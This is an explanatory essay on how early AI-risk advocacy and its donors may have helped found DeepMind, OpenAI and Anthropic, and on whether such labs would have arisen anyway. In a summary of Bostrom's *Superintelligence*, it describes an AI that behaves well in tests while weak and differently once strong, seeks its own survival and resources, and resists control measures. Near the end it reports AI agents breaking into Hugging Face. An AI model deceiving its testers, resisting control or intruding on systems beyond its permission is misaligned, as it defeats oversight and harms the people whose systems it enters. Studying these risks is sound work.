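# How early AI-risk advocacy affected who founded the frontier AI labs

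## The people, forums and donors of early AI-risk advocacy

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have built the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. A group that included Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and set up Anthropic in 2021. All three companies have worked towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task that a person can. Several of their founders and first investors had earlier spent time with people who warned that AGI might kill everyone, or had read their work.

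Early warnings about AI risk came from a small set of writers, charities, conferences and donors between about 2000 and 2015. They concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. People inside and outside that circle have long disagreed about whether its work helped create the companies it had reason to fear, the frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The disagreement is about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that work.

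### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

The network began as an email list. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The institute ran conferences, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that its mailing list perhaps mattered most, because many people first met transhumanist ideas there. He remembered the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and a young self-taught writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The writer Jules Evans, quoted by Roughly Daily, says the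 list had only about 100 people. That figure is secondhand, and membership must have changed over the years, but it gives the order of magnitude.

The Extropians were optimists, and so was Yudkowsky. In January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to their list and two others. The Singularity was the moment when machines cleverer than people would take over the work of invention, and he wanted it soon. On 27 July 2000, when he was 20, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and Brian supplied the start-up money. The institute's stated purpose in its early tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. In 2001 it began work on a programming language, Flare, to help build one, but dropped the project in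 2003.

The organisation at the root of AI-risk advocacy began as a project to build AGI. Yudkowsky later described how his view changed in two stages, and dated each.

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level, would automatically do what was right and would understand it better than people could. By 2000 he thought he had an argument for this. If anything was right, then building a superintelligence was right, and if nothing was, nobody could object. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, recalled that he began to doubt the argument over a small worry that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would presumably rather not die, and Yudkowsky felt he owed it to Atkins to deal with the case. He therefore began to work out how to write a fallback morality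 into a machine, in case the machine did not find the right one by itself. To do that, he had to work through details he had always skipped. The first published result was his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design document from June 2001 that treated a benevolent AI as something engineers had to design.

He still meant to build it soon. The second stage came in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and asked what they would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he now saw "that Nature was allowed to kill me", meaning that good intentions and a better plan than anyone else's gave no protection if the plan was wrong. The honest course was to say that he was not ready to write code, though he added that a person who said this would lose nearly all standing among would-be builders of AGI.

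Both accounts date from 2008 and carry a moral for other AI researchers, so the two awakenings may have been less neat than described, though dated documents fit the outline. The institute's stated purpose changed more slowly than its founder's views. From 2007 its filings referred to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and its research director, Ben Goertzel, led OpenCog, an open-source attempt at AGI that the institute helped to fund. The institute did not adopt the mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", whoever made it, until 2013, by which time it had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Before then, its donors were funding both warnings about AI and efforts to build it.

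In a comment under the 2008 essay, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg objected to Yudkowsky's plan to solve safety first and build AGI second. He wrote that anyone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Anyone who followed Yudkowsky's plan would therefore be unlikely to build AGI first. Another reader replied that there was no point in being first with a machine one could not trust.

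### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

In 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it gained the support of Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. He matched other people's donations up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006, and he joined the board of advisors. Tyler Emerson, the institute's director at the time, told the blog Fight Aging! that Thiel became involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. Emerson had an incentive to say this, but the institute was so small that no other reason for Thiel's interest is obvious.

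The Singularity Institute's accounts show how small it was. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong reader's review of its tax filings, found that three people gave $323,000 in 2007, the bulk of that year's donations: Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed its staff in February 2011, the institute had four full-time employees, paid about $226,000 a year in total, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. It also ran a fellowship programme that cost about $15,000 a month. Thiel's foundation kept giving until 2015, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists its total as $1,627,000.

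These gifts don't show that Thiel shared the fear, because the group he was funding talked about building AGI as well as about its dangers. He has since turned against the warnings altogether. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a talk in which he described the Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

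The institute reached far more people through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as founders, but Emerson insisted at the time that a Stanford academic programme was the organiser and the institute only a co-sponsor. Entry was free that year, and Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006) put the capacity at around 1,800. Later Summits charged for entry. Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 people at the October 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. By 2010 the event was making a small profit. So after the first few years, attendees and sponsors were paying for more of it than donors were.

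About 25 speakers a year covered life extension, brain implants, nanotechnology and robotics alongside machine intelligence at the Summits, and the AI researchers among them mostly described how they hoped to make progress rather than arguing against AI. Of the 21 sessions MIRI lists for the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, only one mentions "Friendly AI" in its title. Hassabis spoke that year on "a new approach to AGI" that would combine neuroscience with machine learning, and Legg spoke on how to measure intelligence. The two used the trip to meet Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype, spoke in 2011 and 2012. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared in 2012 with a group of young people on Thiel fellowships. Other speakers included Peter Norvig of Google and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory,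 both of whom already worked in AI. The speaker lists show that future founders attended, but not whether anyone formed new plans there.

Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute turned from public outreach to mathematical research.

### Oxford, LessWrong and Tallinn

Meanwhile, Bostrom gave the subject an academic base by setting up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give transhumanism a more respectable form. The institute's first money came through the James Martin 21st Century School, which the technology writer James Martin had endowed at the university. The institute had only a handful of researchers in its early years, including Sandberg. But Oxford's standing helped its warnings reach people who would never have read a transhumanist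 mailing list.

Yudkowsky instead wrote for anyone who would read him. In November 2006 Hanson started a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky published hundreds of essays on reasoning, science and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started a new forum, LessWrong, with these essays as its initial content, and the people who gathered there became known as the rationalist community. The Singularity Institute maintained the site and called it "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many of the institute's visiting fellows had discovered it through LessWrong. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky began posting in 2010, brought the institute several of its larger donors. All this cost very little, and none of it depended on a patron such as Thiel.

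Tallinn is the clearest case of a reader who became a funder. He read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, sought him out, and between December 2010 and January 2011 joined another donor, Edwin Evans, in matching gifts to the institute up to $125,000. In May 2011 he argued its case to Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. Timelines notes that Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, was on the first of their calls. Tallinn's own gifts to MIRI have come to $1,631,447, almost exactly Thiel's total, and he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and an existential-risk body at Cambridge. Unlike Thiel, he kept giving. His grants to all causes reached $15–20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety, by the estimate in Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*.

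### Bostrom's book, Puerto Rico and effective altruism

Up to 2013, hardly anyone outside these circles had heard the argument at length. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, put it into a form that scientists and company founders would read.

Bostrom begins the book with the ways a superintelligence might arise. He considers AI the most likely, and asks how quickly it would go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. He defines the speed of improvement as the effort and skill going into making the system smarter, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of that work itself, the effort and skill grow with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays roughly constant, growth is exponential, and the first project to reach that point may gain a lead that nobody can close.

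Bostrom then gives reasons to expect harm. High intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine may not be benevolent. Yet machines with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival and more resources, as Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008. A machine might also behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong, in which case good behavior in tests would be poor evidence of how it would act later. Much of the rest is about control. Builders can limit what a system is able to do or shape what it wants, and Bostrom finds problems with every method of either kind. He also warns that rival teams in a race would be tempted to skimp on safety, and he recommends collaboration.

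A reader could conclude from this either that nobody should build such a machine yet or that careful people should build the first one. Musk and Altman both publicly recommended the book in the year or so before they started OpenAI.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who had also spoken at the Summit, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Tallinn and three others. The institute tried to bring together people who warned about AI risk and people who were building AI. In January 2015 it invited several dozen AI researchers, company leaders and writers on risk to a private conference in Puerto Rico, which Hassabis and Musk attended. The conference led to an open letter supporting research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Within weeks Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, six times what Thiel had given the Singularity Institute in a decade. MIRI's director, Soares (2015),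 announced that its summer 2015 fundraiser, its biggest up to then, had raised $631,957 from 263 donors.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, came to the cause late and with doubts. The movement focused at first on global poverty, and GiveWell was its best-known charity evaluator. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, although the institute's followers kept asking it to. Four years later Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, made AI safety one of its main areas. It has since given MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times Thiel's total. Large-scale money from effective altruism arrived after DeepMind and OpenAI already existed, so it cannot have helped found either of them, but it could have affected Anthropic and what OpenAI did next.

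### Four questions in one

People from this network were indisputably present at the start of the labs. In *The end is nigh*, Alton connects Yudkowsky with DeepMind's first funder and with Altman's decision to start OpenAI. But asking whether the advocates caused the labs combines four separate questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

- Would the labs exist at all? The answer depends on whether the founders had other motives and other sources of money, and on whether somebody else would have started something similar.
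- When would they have appeared, and when would their main results have come? Here the useful evidence is what rival groups were doing at the time and how far behind they were.
- Who would run them, and where? Letters, interviews and funding records bear on this most directly, since they show who introduced whom and what each investor asked for.
- How careful would they be? Only conduct can answer that: what the labs published, held back, tested and spent on safety, compared with labs whose founders had no such ties.

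A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. Two researchers in London want to start an AGI company in 2010. At a conference about the future of AI they meet a rich donor, who pays for their first two years and asks for a safety committee in return. Without the conference, they would have kept looking for money until 2012, when an ordinary investor would have backed them on condition that they move to California, with no committee. The conference therefore brought the company forward by two years, kept it in London and gave it a committee that may or may not have had any power, but the same two people would have founded it anyway. If the researchers would instead have given up in 2011 and taken university jobs, then the conference did create the company. Its effect on timing would then depend on how long another team, perhaps one that had never heard of existential risk, would have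 taken to build the same thing.

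## The view that advocacy created the labs and started a race

Some critics hold that early warnings about AI caused the danger they described. In their account, advocates convinced a few ambitious people that machines smarter than humans were possible and would be enormously powerful. Those people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the three companies then pushed one another to move faster. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) made this argument to a general audience, calling people who warn of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions. But most of the critics who argue it in detail belong to the AI-risk movement or have spent years around it.

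### Who makes the charge

In 2021, in a Twitter thread about whether billionaires deserve their social standing, Yudkowsky wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nothing else the people behind the launch had done in their lives mattered by comparison. Readers remembered him complaining that people working towards AGI had been getting along until Musk ruined that. He had not softened by 2025, when he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, as quoted in Big Think, that launch day was when he realised "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". In both statements he blamed the people who started OpenAI, which leaves open whether the warnings had moved them to start it.

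In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described a suggestion by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen that effective altruists' worry about AI had led to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI as a whole. Nielsen thought this was one of the biggest effects of their worry. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that faster progress was clearly bad, but he said he had not seen effective altruists grapple with the possibility. Open Philanthropy had itself given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

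In January 2023, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who had spent years building the community, told the users of Lightcone's offices in Berkeley, California, why the offices were closing. Habryka ran Lightcone, the team behind LessWrong, and Pace worked with him. Lightcone had provided the offices since August 2021, and 500 to 600 people had used them, many of them working on existential risk. Habryka wrote that the community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three labs. He would feel better about a world without any of them, though he was unsure. He also thought the community had had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning on how soon AGI arrives. In notes from October 2022, he had observed that learning about the danger got people excited about AGI and made them want to race, and did not seem to make them hesitate. Pace complained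 that FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic were collecting the community's money and talent, while older organizations that he trusted more, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, had closed or gone without support.

Neither man had anything obvious to gain from saying that his own work might have done harm, so they are more credible than a hostile journalist. But they were writing less than three months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and the fraud there had shaken their trust in the whole movement. Habryka suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his social circle turn professional.

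Eight days after those messages, on 3 February 2023, Altman made much the same causal claim in public. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reprints his post, which begins, "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had certainly "got many of us interested in AGI", had "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas considered respectable to discuss), and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

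Altman's company exists to build AGI, so he sees speeding up AGI as an achievement. But Yudkowsky had publicly condemned the launch of OpenAI, and Altman may have exaggerated to needle him. Altman is a better source on OpenAI than on DeepMind's funding, since he was there when OpenAI began. In December 2022 Yudkowsky still could not remember ever meeting Altman, so any influence Altman had in mind must have come mainly through Yudkowsky's writing and through other people.

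Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the charge most fully in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay that traces the story from Yudkowsky's ideas to Anthropic. He compares the advocates to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to the building of coal plants. He had moved in rationalist circles for years and says he saw this coming. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why a campaign to raise awareness of AGI would help when it might inspire people to build it. He writes that both already knew the argument and agreed that making things worse was entirely plausible, but that neither explained why the benefits would be larger. This account relies on his memory of a conversation twelve years earlier, and he strongly opposes the advocates' strategy. But Legg had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that whoever put safety first was unlikely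 to build AGI first, so people in the movement were already thinking about who would win a race.

### From the essays to a race

The critics' story has five steps, and each of them needs something to be true that the bare sequence of events doesn't establish.

This view begins with the claim that the ideas of AI-risk advocates drew the founders to AGI. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence explicitly inspired the team that founded OpenAI, and Altman's post supports this. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, told the political writer Yascha Mounk that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety. He also sees concern about safety in the talks that led to OpenAI. But the ideas caused the labs only if these people turned to AGI because of them and would otherwise have worked on something else. A scientist who already meant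 to build AGI, and who enjoyed the company of the few others who took it seriously, would have gone to the same lectures.

The network then supplied the first money. Thiel met DeepMind's founders through a Singularity Institute event, and Tallinn invested early too. In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in AI safety, put together a list of such funding:

| Lab | Funding on Ellen's list |
|---|---|
| DeepMind | Early investments by Tallinn and Musk |
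| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Anthropic | $500 million from FTX, and investments by Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt |

Ellen asked what would have happened if nobody in the movement had offered this money. The critics' argument holds only if no one else would have funded the labs, or would have done so only years later. This is most plausible for DeepMind in 2010, when investors risked looking foolish for backing AGI at all. It is hard to believe of the grant to OpenAI, which arrived more than a year after the lab launched. Anthropic falls in between, because by 2021 ordinary investors had seen what large language models could do, but few had yet invested sums like FTX's.

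On this view, DeepMind's success provoked the founding of OpenAI. Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever both signed the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, and by December both were co-founders of OpenAI. Bostrom had argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could close, which gave anyone who distrusted the current leader a motive to start a second project. The critics' argument depends on this fear having been decisive. The warnings mattered much less if Sutskever and the others would have left for a well-paid laboratory outside Google anyway, or if Musk simply wanted a rival to Google.

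Anthropic came next, when the Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI. According to Landau-Taylor, they cited the rationalists' ideas about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Habryka summarized the company's plan as doing a great deal of work on making AI more capable, so that its founders would have a say when AI became dangerous, and then behaving better than everybody else. He wrote that unless one trusts the people in charge, this amounts to adding another player to an arms race. His criticism holds only if the departures added to the total effort. If the same researchers had stayed at OpenAI and worked just as hard, there would have been one fewer lab but perhaps no less progress.

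Finally, this view requires that competition sped up the field. In an exchange about what AI companies can do for safety, one participant guessed that Anthropic had sped up AI by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a rival. The other replied that it was a big leap from a product coming out some months early to transformative AI arriving early by the same amount. The reply is fair, because a company may release a finished model early without having trained it any sooner. But an early release can still speed up research if it frightens competitors and attracts investors, and ChatGPT's release clearly did both.

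Habryka also described how safety work could have sped up AI development without any rivalry between the three labs. Researchers worried about safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He guessed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, brought a huge rise in investment, and perhaps set Microsoft and Google racing each other towards AGI. Landau-Taylor adds that from 2015 to 2022 effective altruism's leaders backed a pipeline that took talented people into the labs, and that the movement's conferences invited lab leaders to speak and to hire. In 2021, the job board of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, still listed OpenAI jobs outside safety.

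Landau-Taylor concedes that people worried about AI risk in 2013 were wrong about the kind of race to expect. They imagined safety researchers racing against a foreign government's project, as in the Space Race, but the race turned out to be among American companies competing for profit. This concession is awkward for the critics because commercial competition is the part of the story that AI-risk advocacy is least needed to explain.

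Even if each of the five steps had a generous 80 per cent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all five would be true only about one time in three. But the critics don't need all five, because the advocates had several chances to speed up AI development and one would have been enough. *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference reached OpenAI's founders directly, and would have done so even if DeepMind had found its first investors elsewhere. FTX's money could have helped Anthropic however OpenAI came about. Showing that Thiel was replaceable would therefore weaken the critics' case without refuting it.

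### How many years?

The closing of the Lightcone offices set off an argument about how large the speed-up had been. A safety researcher asked Habryka whether by "quite large" he meant more than a decade, rather than something between 6 and 48 months. Habryka answered that an expected speed-up of a decade seemed "quite extreme", and that he gave maybe a 3 per cent chance to one of more than ten years. Another commenter, who was "very angry about what happened", put the expected speed-up at around five years. A member of the team that had revived LessWrong in 2017 was surprised that the figure was so low, having thought people meant 10 to 40 years. That person would not have given up LessWrong's entire history, including its explanation of the alignment problem, to get five years back.

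"In expectation" here means an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who gives even odds to two years and to eight years also expects five. So the angry commenter and Habryka, neither of whom derived the number from data, may hardly have disagreed about it.

These guesses differ from the larger ones mostly in what they assume about hardware. Habryka saw no argument for a delay of more than a decade unless chips had stopped improving. As computing power gets cheaper, experiments that only a committed AGI company would pay for in one year come within reach of an ordinary company a few years later, and of a hobbyist some time after that, so somebody eventually tries them. He did not think AGI arriving soon was overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even with any one of its causes missing, but he thought cheap hardware limited the delay.

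The researcher who had put the question to him worked this out in more detail. If the community did help found DeepMind and similar companies early, their belief in AGI made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, which would otherwise have looked silly, and their demand for better algorithms and chips brought both forward. Serious work on AGI therefore began earlier, but the date of AGI itself moved by much less, because people who started later would have had better machines. Gamers would have kept paying for powerful graphics chips, and sooner or later someone would have noticed that the chips were useful for AI. The late starters would then have benefited from a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power already cheap and plentiful when they first used it for large AI models.

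He estimated that even a ten-year head start would bring AGI forward by less than four years. Suppose that serious work began in 2010 and leads to AGI in 2030. If it had begun in 2020 instead, his estimate implies that AGI would arrive before 2034, after under 14 years of work rather than 20. That is possible if progress comes mainly from trying many designs on ever larger machines, as he believed, but not if it depends on a series of insights, each of which has to wait for the one before. He also allowed that, with the later start, graphics cards would probably have less circuitry built specially for AI. If much of the fall in the cost of AI computing came from chips designed for the labs and paid for by their orders, the late starters would have worse machines than he assumed, and the delay would be longer.

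All these estimates assume that the community gave the labs an early start, which one reader of Habryka's messages questioned. The reader accepted the claim for Anthropic but was less sure about OpenAI and DeepMind. To the reader, the argument about OpenAI seemed to be that effective altruists had held a lot of conferences. The reader wrote that saying key people had talked at such events "feels quite different" from saying that OpenAI would not exist without them. Another commenter named researchers who would have been working on AI if LessWrong had never existed, including Sutskever, Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

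The doubt about meetings is serious, because a conference on the future of AI invites people who already care about the subject, so its guests will include future founders whether or not the talks change anyone's plans. The list of names is weaker evidence. It shows that neural network research would very likely have continued, but most of those scientists worked in universities or for large companies, and a field can advance for years without anyone starting a company to build AGI.

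Habryka had seen a similar problem in his own evidence. People worried about AGI had been responsible for a very substantial share of the progress towards it, which suggested to him that the worry had caused some of that progress. But he recognized that clever people who are open to strange ideas may be drawn both to worrying about AGI and to researching it, in which case they would have made much of that progress without hearing a warning. He thought this explanation somewhat less likely.

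## The view that such labs would have arisen anyway

If the founders would have worked on AGI without ever hearing a warning, the advocates deserve little blame or credit for the companies. Some people go further and say that these particular founders hardly mattered either. By the 2010s, neural networks were decades old, the internet had filled up with text and images, and gamers had paid for the development of fast graphics chips. On this view, somebody was bound to combine these, and events would have gone much the same way without the Singularity Summits or *Superintelligence*.

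### Inventions that arrive twice

This argument is a century old. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both came up with the telephone. An invention is mostly a new combination of things that already exist. Once boats and steam engines exist, many people can put an engine in a boat, and it matters less whether any one of them is a genius. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, although nobody can know in advance what they will be.

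Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 and argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, quotes the passage. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton saw discoveries with only one discoverer as multiples that somebody had cut short. Scientists hurry to publish because they expect rivals to beat them, and after one of them has published, the others have no reason to finish. On this view, someone else would have developed Darwin's theory if he had not done so first.

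By Merton's reasoning, the lack of a second DeepMind in 2010 proves little, because another group might have been two years away and given up when it heard about the first. But Merton counts discoveries made once as well as those made twice as support for his theory, so the theory can't show whether such a group existed. Showing that someone else was ready to start a similar company requires separate evidence, such as an abandoned business plan or a rival who was already looking for money.

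Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's idea on a far larger scale than his 264 cases by looking for papers that had displaced the same older work. For each paper, they counted the later papers that cited it but not the works it built on, those that cited both, and those that cited only the older works. The paper's score was the first count minus the second, divided by the total of all three. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 130 cite only the older works, the score is (60 − 10) / 200, or 0.25. From more than 40 million journal articles, they selected the 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, then grouped those that had displaced the same older work.

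They found that breakthroughs do come in groups. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof, in 1936 and 1937. Their DNA example is weaker, because they count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's X-ray data.

Li and colleagues found a long tail, in which a few breakthroughs had a great many discoverers and most had few. If discoverers had come along independently and at a steady rate, most breakthroughs would have had close to the average number. So one cannot assume that the average applies to AGI companies in 2010, because the number depends on how crowded the field was. Thiel and Tallinn gave DeepMind funding, and Li and colleagues also conclude that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen, even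 if they do not decide whether they happen.

### Cheap computing and large profits

The most forceful recent version of the argument rests on economics. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate entire jobs, so they have a commercial interest in believing that nobody can prevent such automation.

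People who hold this view argue that each technology depends on earlier ones and is invented soon after the last requirement is met. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that a society can refuse a technology only if something else does the job nearly as well. The United States could turn away from nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. In their view, AI has no substitute because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that went without it would soon fall behind. They add that the first company to automate a large part of human work would make enormous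 profits, so somebody will always be willing to try.

Their only evidence about dates in AI concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that the computing power needed to train a model of that level became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If this is right, no amount of enthusiasm could have produced GPT-4 much earlier. But OpenAI is one of the companies that might not have existed without AI-risk advocacy. The two-year gap shows how quickly a company set on AGI used the chips, and a company without that aim might have waited much longer.

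As Habryka pointed out, falling costs would have limited the delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AGI lab will pay $64 million to train a model with no proven use, and a cautious company will risk only $4 million. The cost has to halve four times before the cautious company tries. That takes eight years if the cost halves every two years, or four if better chips and better methods together halve it every year. The cautious company might also raise its budget as soon as anyone showed that a smaller model could make money, which would shorten the delay. The economic argument makes it very hard to believe that nobody would ever have built large models, but it is compatible with a delay of several years.

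### The same technology, or the same labs on the same dates?

People who say that the labs were inevitable may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that without the early advocates, labs with similar aims and resources would have appeared within a year or two of when they did. The weak claim is that somebody would have built the same technology eventually. Only the strong claim implies that the advocates didn't speed anything up, because the weak claim could be true even if their work brought AGI forward by ten years.

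Most of the evidence supports only the weak claim, that such labs would have arisen eventually. Lawyers for Bell and Gray went to the patent office on the same day, but Ogburn and Thomas's list also includes discoveries made decades apart. Immanuel Kant published the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas in 1755, and Pierre-Simon Laplace published it in 1796. Three botanists repeated Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity in 1900, 35 years later. If AGI companies were inevitable in the way that Mendel's results were, a world without DeepMind, which was founded in 2010, might not have had one until 2045.

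Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Spanish and the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, money, bureaucrats and the number zero. This is striking evidence that societies develop in similar ways, but their timing differed. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years later than in Mesopotamia, and the Aztecs had no carts. The essay's examples of failed prohibition, such as Britain's ban on exporting machinery and the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, show that technology spreads despite bans, but they are little help in estimating how much later a technology would have come if its first enthusiasts had never met.

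Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can delay a technology, and they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or leave it to others. The essay closes with a job advertisement for engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the people who join can make the technology arrive sooner.

Even the weak claim has critics. The Cosmos Institute calls the essay's outlook "technocalvinism" and argues that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues leave out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together, in which case it could choose its technologies deliberately. These objections are good ones against a forecast but weaker against a claim about the past. Without the advocates, fewer people would have called for restraint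 in the 2010s, so a ban on AGI research would have been even less likely.

### One company fewer in 2026

One estimate seems to support the strong claim. Scott Alexander, one of the rationalist community's best-known writers, thought that removing any one company would slow AI down by less than 10 per cent. He gave this estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and people argued about whether a single company should stop building more powerful systems.

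He added that even this would require the company to keep its researchers and computers from going elsewhere, which he thought implausible. More likely, the researchers would join competitors, cloud providers would find other customers, and the leading project would end up with more talent and computing power than before, which might speed up progress. The number is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound for an industry in which several leading companies are close together.

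In 2010 there was no other well-funded AGI company for DeepMind's founders to join if they had failed to raise money. In 2015 there were some alternatives, since Ilya Sutskever and others who joined OpenAI could have worked at Google, which by then owned DeepMind.

A company that quits in 2026 has also already had most of its influence. It has published research, trained people who now work elsewhere, and shown investors and rivals what is possible. Those effects outlast the company, but they would not have happened if nobody had founded it. Its absence from the start could therefore matter far more than Alexander's figure suggests. Small slowdowns also add up over time. If the field had moved 10 per cent more slowly since OpenAI was founded, it would now be about a year behind.

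### Founders and a disreputable goal

Multiple discovery is a theory about ideas and devices, not organizations such as labs. The Hall–Héroult process is the same whoever discovers it, but a company has particular owners, rules and people, and different founders would have chosen differently. Bell and Gray reached the telephone at nearly the same time, which left open who would run the business. They filed on the same day, Bell fifth and Gray thirty-ninth. Americans would have had telephones in either case, but Bell received the patent, and the company that grew out of it dominated the country's telephone service for about a century.

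A defender of inevitability could argue that new kinds of organisation, like inventions, arise once conditions are right, and cite DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all set out to build AGI between 2010 and 2021. But Bell and Gray's work on the telephone is good evidence for this view of inventions because neither was copying the other. Many of OpenAI's founders had DeepMind in mind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the three companies are closer to one case than to three. Google Brain and other labs outside the AI-risk network are a better comparison.

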